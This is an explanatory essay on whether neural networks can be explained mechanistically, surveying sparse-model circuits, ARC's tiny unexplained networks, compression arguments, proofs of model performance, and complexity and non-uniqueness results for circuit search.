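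The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, so the model closes the string with the matching mark. Only 41 connections link the main components to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers therefore think they could have found it by reading the weights, without knowing the task.

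A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose the model uses two brackets when the average is above 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, so it correctly uses two. In a nested list of 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05, so it should wrongly use one. Gao and colleagues found that long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that ordinary networks may use a similar method.

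This is probably the most detailed explanation so far of anything a language model does, but it also has the clearest drawbacks. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. In the third, which tracks a variable's type, concepts were less neatly separated. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both in training and in use. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero makes a model more readable but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

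Gao and colleagues conclude that their method cannot fully explain the most advanced models, or produce readable models that match them. They see two ways forward. One is to train sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model, and look in dense models for the patterns found in the sparse ones. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to use the other mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect.

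*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in a dense model.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes models that limit the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. The main model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each and keeps only the eight largest activations per layer at each token. To measure how readable its neurons are, the researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons and then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer with about the same loss. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

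For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduces 95% of that. Some respond to individual words, some respond to the character's hunger, and others promote verbs such as "eat". Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search for 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, they reached 95% with at most 50 neurons. The median was 12 neurons.

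These circuits are small partly because they leave things out. They contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain what the attention heads contribute. In the "eat" example, the word kept 20% of its original probability after the researchers disabled all 11 neurons, so other parts of the network also contribute to predicting it. Each circuit also explains only one word after one prompt.

Sparse activations seem to require fewer extra resources than sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires MLPs only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. But the estimate comes from small models trained on children's stories, and it may not hold for models that have to learn far more.

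### Circuit tracing in a production model

Anthropic (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in public use. The method relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding activations. The researchers replace the MLPs with a transcoder that spans several layers, so they can follow readable features instead of polysemantic neurons. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where one feature may represent Jordan and another sport, and together they may activate a third for a discussion of basketball. For each prompt, Anthropic's researchers draw an "attribution graph" showing how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

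The features come from the transcoder, so they may differ from the ones the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues could test this on their sparse model because they knew its true directions. A transcoder's directions scored 0.71 on average and an SAE's 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports Anthropic's choice of a transcoder, but the test conditions were unusually favourable. The transcoder had the same structure as the MLP it was imitating, with the right number of features and the right number active at once, and nobody knows these numbers for a production model.

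Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao and colleagues point out that the method also does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the connections between features are too noisy to read in general, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately. Later work has made some progress on attention, but superposition across heads still tends to prevent simple circuits.

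As the networks get larger, the explanations cover less. The account of modular addition applies to every input the network can receive. The GPT-2 circuit covers one kind of sentence, and an attribution graph covers one answer to one prompt. Researchers have found real mechanisms in a large model, which counts against the view that such models are impenetrable. But even a long list of these findings would explain the whole model only if someone could show how the mechanisms combine and what they leave out.

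### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Some of the hardest cases for optimists are very small networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with eight to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest.

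| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

ARC's demanding standard is that an explanation should let someone estimate how often a network is right by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. The practical test is whether this estimate is at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

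The ten-parameter network passes easily. Its output follows a simple formula within each of six regions of possible inputs, and ARC checked the regions one by one. With only a few calculations, this gave an estimated error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by random testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

For full understanding, ARC adds a stricter test. It measures, in bits, the surprising facts an explanation has to take from the weights, plus any surprise that remains about the accuracy. The total should be no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. The ten-parameter network needs about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of its weights, four for comparisons within regions, and 22 for two pairs of numbers that are almost exactly equal. ARC considers this plausible for what training had to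 achieve.

Checking every region does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for features instead and found some. For example, after the first two numbers in a list that begins 3, 9, one neuron holds roughly 3 (the largest number before the latest one) and another holds roughly 6 (the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum).

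Other neurons hold the maximum of the list with one number left out, after subtracting the latest number. These help find the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out 3 or 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out 9 gives 7, the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

But ARC could account for only five of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons in this way. Most of the others have too many strong connections to separate. ARC also couldn't match most of them to neurons in its hand-built version, or keep track of the errors its approximations introduced. People outside ARC have since described the roles of more neurons, but they consider their accounts incomplete.

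Researchers can explain a network with 227,000 weights but not one with 432 parameters, partly because ARC holds the smaller network to a stricter standard than the ablation tests that Nanda and colleagues used on the larger one. The larger network, which does modular addition, is also very repetitive. Dozens of its neurons work on the same circle, so a few formulas describe most of it. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which gives optimists some hope for large networks if they are repetitive too.

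ARC thinks that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much into partly understanding enormously complex ones. That view supports premise (3), that progress has been limited by a lack of time, people and ideas. It gives less support to premise (4), that more of these would be enough, because ARC has already put substantial effort into the 432-parameter network and says that even an estimate as good as random testing would be a major breakthrough. Large language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so explaining a large language model completely will probably require explaining networks like these first.

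## Whether a network can be too complex for any human-sized explanation

ARC has not managed to fully explain a network with 432 parameters, and advanced language models have many billions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that such models are probably too complex for any explanation a person could use. If so, premise (1), that there is an account humans can understand, is false for the networks people most want to understand.

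### The argument from complexity

Their argument has four premises:

- Advanced AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of parts joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only when there are enough parts.
- A model's abilities depend on its weights, which fill terabytes.
- An explanation that a person can grasp is tiny, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.
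- Compressing a model that far loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often where the danger lies.

An explanation short enough to use would therefore leave out what matters most for safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott also list interpretability methods that have disappointed researchers, but that list is evidence about the field's record, not about whether networks are too complex to explain.

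Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. They also cite Polanyi's paradox, that "we know more than we can tell". For example, drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many subconscious factors played a part. Hendrycks and Hiscott think an AI model's reasoning is likely to be just as hard to spell out.

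Hinton's remark is good evidence that programmers could not have thought of a short set of rules unaided, but weaker evidence that nobody could find such rules by studying a trained network. Polanyi's paradox also applies less directly to networks than to people, because researchers can inspect every part of a network, while drivers can't inspect their own neurons. Potts argues that networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built.

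However, nobody designed the algorithm that training produced, and full access to the network doesn't reduce the number of factors behind a decision. If 10,000 small influences led a driver to choose a parking space, a complete list of them would hardly help anyone understand the choice.

### The right level of description

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and that nobody explains an animal by starting from subatomic particles. But biologists do explain the mechanism by which a heart pumps blood, using larger parts such as its muscle and valves. So the comparison is a reason to choose units larger than single weights, which features and circuits already are.

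Larger units work well when the details inside them cancel out. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a gas expands, because the path of any one molecule makes no difference. In a computer program, by contrast, one wrong character can change the result. Networks resemble both. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that a model's overall behaviour often changes little when researchers remove entire layers. But in the modular-addition network, removing any one of the five frequencies significantly increased the loss.

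Nonlinearity does make networks harder to summarise. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with and without it. Suppose a network has 50 layers, each with a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights. If the layers only multiply and add, all 50 grids can be combined into one, which reduces 50 million numbers to one million without changing any answer. With a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers, the grids can't be combined this way.

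Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons or circuits. For example, researchers might record a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements, take the average difference between them as a direction for honesty, and add that direction to the activations to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used representation engineering to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, remove hazardous knowledge from them, and edit their values. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that safety research can make significant progress without mechanistic understanding.

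This is a serious alternative for anyone who mainly wants control, but it doesn't avoid the problem of rare cases. A direction is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, taken from a limited set of examples, so it compresses the model drastically too. It could work on ordinary statements and fail on an unusual one. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that they only need to check whether the model complies, not explain how, but those checks would also have to cover unusual cases.

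### How much of the description one question needs

If a network's weights took up one terabyte and every byte were a character of text, they would make about 170 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 1,200 years to finish. Nobody could understand a network by reading an explanation that long.

A human-sized explanation can be much longer than a paragraph. A one-gigabyte explanation would be a million times longer than a one-kilobyte paragraph, but a thousand times shorter than a terabyte of weights. Divided among 1,000 specialists, it would come to about 170,000 words each, the length of a couple of books. Together they could understand the network, much as engineers understand an airliner that none of them could explain alone.

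One person may also need only a small part of the account. Suppose a payroll program has a million lines, and an employee asks why this month's pay is £40 lower. An engineer might find the reason by reading the 300 lines that deal with hours, tax and pension contributions. This works because the program is organised so that the other lines can't affect the result, and that organisation matters more than the program's length. If any line could change any number, the engineer would have to rule out interference from all the others. A million lines form about 500 billion pairs, so it would be hopeless to check even the interactions between two lines.

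Korznikov and colleagues' small circuits suggest that language models are partly organised in this way. But the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that tracing only the main route can be misleading.

Some short questions about a network require its whole description. Asking whether a model will ever help with a serious crime is like asking whether an encyclopedia contains any libellous sentence, because someone has to check every article. Asking why the model gave a particular answer is more like looking up Peru, which takes one article. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is much stronger for questions that require checking everything. Even then, no single person has to remember the whole encyclopedia, as long as people or computers can check each article separately.

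### Facts, algorithms and exceptions

The encyclopedia also shows that a long description isn't always hard to understand. Most of it is facts, and a reader who knows how the articles are arranged can find any of them without having to grasp them all at once. If much of a language model's weight file stores facts in a similar way, the part that people have to grasp could be far smaller than the file.

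Listing an algorithm's results doesn't explain the algorithm. A table of every product from 0 × 0 to 999 × 999 has a million entries, but long multiplication can be described on one page, and it gives every entry correctly, including those that almost nobody will look up. So compression doesn't have to lose rare cases. When a rule has exceptions, people can often list them separately, as textbooks do with irregular verbs.

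The surprise test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used on its ten-parameter network can also compare explanations of this kind. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies the test to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs, which is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads. Each row of the table adds the surprise in an explanation to the surprise that remains after it.

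| Explanation | In the explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 bit | about 106 bits | about 107 bits |
| The bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last explanation uses less than a tenth as many bits as the bare list of outputs, yet it accounts for every input, because the circuit computes "X or not X". By the same method, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

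In reply to such examples, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, it might be possible to make the model itself far smaller and more efficient. This is true of modular addition, where one line of ordinary code can replace the entire network. The reply is stronger for language models, because companies would save a great deal of money if they could shrink a leading model to a few pages of code, and none has done so. This makes a complete description of that length unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a long, well-organised one.

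They also quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that explaining tends to make learners search for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions. This is a good reason to distrust an explanation until someone has searched for cases that contradict it, but the search doesn't have to rely on human attention.

### The principle of explanatory optimism

Even a well-organised description would be useless if nobody could understand its terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it but nobody can translate it into terms that humans understand. A concept that people don't have yet doesn't count if they could learn it. For example, a chess program might judge positions by a pattern that players have no word for, but the pattern wouldn't be alien if players could learn to recognise it from examples.

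According to the strong form of the principle of explanatory optimism, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences. According to the weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless at least the weak form is true. If most of the important concepts in a network's computation are alien, no explanation can be both faithful and understandable to people, however many researchers work on it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise describes the field as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description humans can understand.

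This argument shows only that the field needs the principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that it is true, and they ask other researchers to define it precisely and then prove it. It is not yet clear which intelligences belong to the class, or how to measure "most". If "most" means a share of typical behaviour, the weak form could be true even if the behaviour that matters for safety were incomprehensible.

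They do give a reason to expect that networks contain something to explain. A network that performs well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, because a network trained on purely random data can only memorise it. Those regularities make it possible to describe the network's behaviour more briefly than by listing its answer to every possible prompt, but the weights are already far shorter than that list. So generalisation doesn't show that there is any description shorter than the weights, let alone one that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a related gap when they point out that a zip file is a compressed version of its contents but isn't obviously easier to understand.

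They also draw an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can similarly explain any mind of a comparable class. But someone with enough paper and patience can simulate a network by doing every multiplication by hand, without understanding it, so the analogy would need a further step from simulation to understanding.

Suppose researchers isolated a part of a network that clearly affected its behaviour, and people with good tools and plenty of time still couldn't learn to predict when that part would be active, although another network could. If this kept happening with important parts of many models, the weak form of explanatory optimism would look doubtful. A failure to explain something isn't enough by itself. The unexplained neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network, for example, are not evidence of this kind, because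 the network only finds the second-largest number in a list, which hardly requires an alien concept. The difficulty seems to come from the many connections between its neurons. So a network could be too tangled to explain even if people could understand every concept in it.

### Turning explanations into proofs

To assess the argument about compression, researchers need to know how much a short explanation leaves out.

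Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Attention rises about 3.4-fold each time a number goes up by one, so if a list contains 20 and 21, the 21 gets more than three times as much attention as the 20 and has more influence on the answer.

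A proof here is mainly a calculation on the weights that gives an accuracy the network is certain to reach. Researchers can get the exact figure by running the network on all 16.8 million possible lists, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding. They can also state, with no work, that the accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should let them prove a high figure with a short calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour this test because it rewards explanations that are accurate and simple.

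One shortcut uses the network's structure to greatly reduce the number of lists to check. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must get 10, 25, 40, 7 right, for example, if it gets certain simpler lists right, such as 10, 10, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. These simpler lists have the same largest number and the same last number as the original, and at most one other number. Shorter proofs also rely on the explanation of what the attention head does.

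| Method of proof | Calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The researchers tried 102 strategies. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the explanation matched the network more closely. But the guarantee also depended on the researchers' mathematical skill. The last two rows use the same explanation, and the guarantee doubled when the researchers estimated the errors more cleverly.

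### What the unexplained remainder means

All the proofs are about the same networks, whose true accuracy averages 99.9%. The guarantees fall because the explanation leaves out small, apparently patternless numbers in the weights, and the proof has to cover the worst way these could combine. Suppose leaving them out causes 100 errors of 0.01 each. If the errors have random signs, they will mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1. In the worst case, they add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof can't guarantee it.

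Gross and colleagues found an extreme case of this. The direct route that bypasses the attention head contributes almost nothing to the network's answers. Yet when they simplified this route to its main pattern and bounded the rest with a standard method, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, compared with 63% using a method better suited to the network.

This partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. Even a tiny network has a remainder that the explanation doesn't cover, and the guarantee weakens as the explanation gets shorter. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why the resulting errors don't build up from layer to layer. But the remainder in these networks appears to be mostly noise, and their results don't show that it handles rare cases. A person could understand how the network finds the largest number without knowing anything about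 the remainder.

A proof treats harmless noise and a hidden mechanism alike, so the Alignment Research Center considers proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It proposes assuming that the unexplained remainder has no structure until someone finds some, just as people assume that about a tenth of the digits of π are zeros although nobody has proved it. On the same kind of network, its researchers' estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But such estimates are open to revision, and the approach depends on a thorough search for structure. An estimate for the bank's network would be wrong until someone discovered the mechanism that responds to the word "invoice".

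Later work has extended the proofs to harder networks, with similar gaps. Yip and colleagues studied the MLP in a network that does modular addition by the pizza method. They found that each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together they approximate the total area. They used this to prove that the error was at most 48–70% of the quantity the neurons compute, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3–5%. They attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

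A fuller explanation can improve a proof considerably. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier studies had explained such networks in conflicting ways, and neither explanation led to a useful guarantee of accuracy. The 2024 study found structure that both had missed, which made it possible to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of its networks, with a calculation three times faster than trying every input. In these cases, part of what had looked like an unexplained remainder was an unnoticed mechanism.

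Each of these proofs took expert work on one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared list of features. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. The largest problem was that several features often affect the same neuron, and knowing the features isn't enough to explain how they interact.

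Some of this complexity may come from the choice of features. The researchers trained other crosscoders with a penalty that encourages one feature to dominate each neuron. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in a middle layer, the crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. So a network can be easier to summarise in one set of features than in another, although too strong a penalty makes the crosscoder less accurate.

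In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated guaranteed limits on how far SAEs and transcoders can depart from the models they stand in for. They tested five families of language models and found that replacing a single word with a synonym could change many of the most active features. Retraining one SAE reduced the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 after such changes. The language model may be partly responsible, since its next-word prediction also changed in 21% of the single-synonym tests. Their method works on one layer at a time and can't yet handle a complete model.

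Estimates that don't come with a proof have gone further on rare cases. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated a network's average output without running it on any examples. They used the weights to work out how the activations in each layer would be distributed, starting with averages and correlations and adding finer details when they needed more precision. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, this was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than testing random inputs, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. This is evidence against the claim that any summary must lose the rare cases, but the networks were untrained and had random weights, so there were no learned mechanisms for a summary to leave out.

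These summaries are also not meant for people to read. For a layer of 256 neurons, the correlations alone come to more than 32,000 numbers. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". If it succeeds on large trained networks, a computer might estimate how often a model will do something dangerous, even though nobody could explain why.

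## What proofs of computational hardness and non-uniqueness show

Even if a large network has an explanation that people could understand, finding it might take more computation than anyone will ever have. Premise (2), that no theorem or law of nature prevents people from finding such an explanation, would then be false. Computer scientists have proved that some searches for circuits are intractable in general. Other results raise the opposite worry, that explanations are too easy to find because many different ones pass the same tests.

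### Searching for the smallest circuit

Suppose someone wants to know which neurons in a 40-neuron network produce its answer to a particular input. Each neuron is either in the circuit or out of it, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible circuits, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million circuits a second would take about 13 days to test them all. Each extra neuron doubles the number of circuits, so for 80 neurons the same computer would take 38 billion years.

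A search can be easy even when it has a huge number of candidates. Navigation software finds the shortest of a vast number of routes across a city in moments, because it can rule out most of them without examining them. Proving that circuit search is hard requires showing that it has no shortcut of this kind.

*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether an MLP has a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of neurons. A sufficient circuit is one that still gives the network's answer without the other neurons. The result holds both when the circuit has to match the network on one known input (the local version) and when it has to match on every possible input (the global version).

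Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the steps grow with the cube of the size, for example, a network twice as large takes eight times as long. A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would also give one for a large family of problems in scheduling, logistics and logic. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The hardness results depend on this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

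The proof starts from Clique, a well-known NP-hard problem in which the task is to find a certain number of people in a group who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues turn any such group into a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. A group of 12 people with 26 such pairs becomes a network of 40 neurons. That network has a sufficient circuit of 12 neurons exactly when four of the people all know each other. The circuit consists of the four neurons for those people, the six for their pairs, and the two extra ones. So a fast way to find the smallest circuit in any network would also solve Clique quickly.

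The proof allows the searcher to read every weight and run any experiment, so full access to a network doesn't remove the difficulty.

### Small circuits and approximate answers

The search can be hard even when the circuit is small. A network of 40 neurons has 658,008 possible circuits of five neurons, which a computer could test in under a second. But a network of 40,000 neurons has about 850 billion billion, which would take 27 million years to test.

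A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the rapidly growing part of the work depends only on a quantity that stays small, such as the size of the circuit. If finding a five-neuron circuit took 2⁵ steps for each neuron in the network, 40,000 neurons would need only 1.28 million steps. Adolfi and colleagues proved that circuit search has no method of this kind, assuming another widely believed conjecture. Limiting the size of the circuit, the number of inputs and outputs, or the size of the weights doesn't make such a method possible.

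Guaranteeing a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest is also hard. Suppose a fast method always found a circuit at most five neurons larger than the smallest. Researchers could then join six copies of a network into one large network and run the method on that. At most five copies could contain surplus neurons, so the circuit in at least one copy would be the smallest possible. Researchers would then have a fast way to find the smallest circuit, which contradicts the first result.

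Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast methods that can get arbitrarily close, in percentage terms, to the smallest size, and fast methods that find the right answer with high probability on every network. These results don't by themselves exclude a looser guarantee that would be good enough for many purposes, such as a circuit never more than twice the smallest size.

### Which questions are easier

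In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), the same three researchers extended the analysis to other questions about circuits and showed that circuit search stays hard in networks with few layers. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means not solvable in polynomial time if P ≠ NP.

| Question | For known inputs | For every possible input |
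|---|---|---|
| Is there a small circuit that gives the network's answer by itself? | Hard | Even harder |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the answer? | Hard | Hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that carries over another input's answer when someone pastes in their activations? | Hard | Hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | Hard | Hard |
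| Does the answer survive the loss of any few neurons from a given set? | Hard, but feasible if the set is small | Hard, but feasible if the set and the number of input units are small |
| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another? | Easy | Unknown |
| Which circuit is sufficient and includes at least one neuron it can't do without? | Easy | Unknown |

The columns differ in the first row because global answers take more work to check than local ones. Researchers can check a circuit on one input by running it once and comparing its output with the network's. Checking it on every combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs may take 1.1 trillion runs. When answers are quick to check, researchers can translate the search into a logic puzzle and give it to a SAT solver, a type of program that solves many hard problems well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is possible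 for the local version of the first question but not for the global one. They think this difference partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on test data and then fail elsewhere, as the bank's circuit did on payments marked "invoice".

The last question in the table is tractable for one input because a researcher can remove neurons from the whole network one at a time until the answer changes. The circuit just before the change is sufficient, and it needs the neuron whose removal changed the answer. For 40 neurons, this takes at most 40 runs. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal because it may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

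They point out that a popular automated method for finding circuits works in much the same way, going through components one at a time and deleting those whose removal has little effect on the model's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This could explain why such methods find interesting circuits on some tasks but often produce bloated or unfaithful ones on others.

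### Are trained networks easier than the worst case?

These theorems refute premise (2) only if it means that some method can find the smallest circuit in any possible network. Optimists need only clear explanations of the networks that training produces. An explanation with 30 neurons might be perfectly clear even if another with 26 exists.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The 40-neuron network above is hard to analyse because Adolfi and colleagues designed it to encode a hard puzzle. Training might rarely or never produce anything like it. Finding the best weights for a network is also NP-hard, yet training routinely finds good ones. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network does modular addition without searching through subsets of neurons, because they noticed regular waves in the weights.

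The comparison with training has a weakness, because a bad explanation is much harder to recognise than failed training. Developers can easily check whether training has worked by measuring the loss on new text, but a bad explanation may pass every test researchers think of running.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that some trained networks might have a structure that makes circuit search easy. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree and miss what they are supposed to find. But poor methods would fail in these ways even if the search were easy, so this evidence doesn't show that finding circuits in trained networks is as hard as in the worst case.

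Still, optimists can't assume that trained networks are easier to search. They need to identify a property that makes the search fast, explain why training produces it, and find it in large models. Candidates include few connections, as in Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, and repetition, as in the network for modular addition. A third is the tendency of networks to represent concepts as directions, which would let researchers look for directions instead of arbitrary groups of neurons. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of how training produces this tendency. It also reports that in realistic networks the tendency can rise and fall during training and seldom becomes perfect, so a search that relies on it would probably miss something.

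The hardness results also bear on premise (4), because they apply to any method, whether people or machines carry it out. In an exhaustive search, doubling the number of researchers lets them handle only one more neuron in the same time. If large trained networks resemble the worst case, more time and people will achieve very little. New ideas could still help, by exploiting a structure that nobody has noticed or by replacing an intractable question with an easier one that is nearly as useful.

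### One network, several explanations

A search for an explanation can also fail by finding several that fit. Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied this by training networks on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that Méloux and colleagues also found that several algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

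A hand-built example shows how this happens. The network below computes XOR with four neurons:

- Neuron 1 = ReLU(A − B)
- Neuron 2 = ReLU(B − A)
- Neuron 3 = ReLU(A + B)
- Neuron 4 = ReLU(A + B − 1)

It adds the first three activations, subtracts twice the fourth, and answers "true" if the score is above 0.5.

| A, B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
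| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | True |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | True |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | False |

Of the 16 possible subsets of these neurons, six give the right answer on all four inputs. Two of the six fail if any neuron is removed, and these two smallest circuits use different algorithms. The first uses neurons 1 and 2 to check whether either input is larger than the other. The second uses neurons 3 and 4 to count the inputs that are on and cancel the result if both are.

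The circuit that researchers find can depend on the order in which they test neurons. Suppose they delete neurons one at a time and put back any whose removal changes an answer. If they go in order from neuron 1, they are left with neurons 3 and 4. If they start with neuron 3 and then neuron 4, they are left with neurons 1 and 2. If they work backwards from neuron 4, they keep it because neuron 3 causes a wrong answer without it. They then delete neuron 3 and are left with neurons 1, 2 and 4, although neuron 4 no longer does anything useful.

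The conflict in this network disappears if the goal is a complete account instead of the smallest circuit, because the network runs both algorithms at once. A good explanation would describe all four neurons. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a similar case.

A harder problem is that neurons 3 and 4 can themselves be read in two ways. Neuron 3 could mean "A or B" and neuron 4 "A and B", so that the pair computes "A or B, but not both". Or neuron 3 could be a count and neuron 4 a correction to it. If researchers run the pair alone and paste in activations from other inputs, but look only at the true-or-false answers, both readings predict every result correctly.

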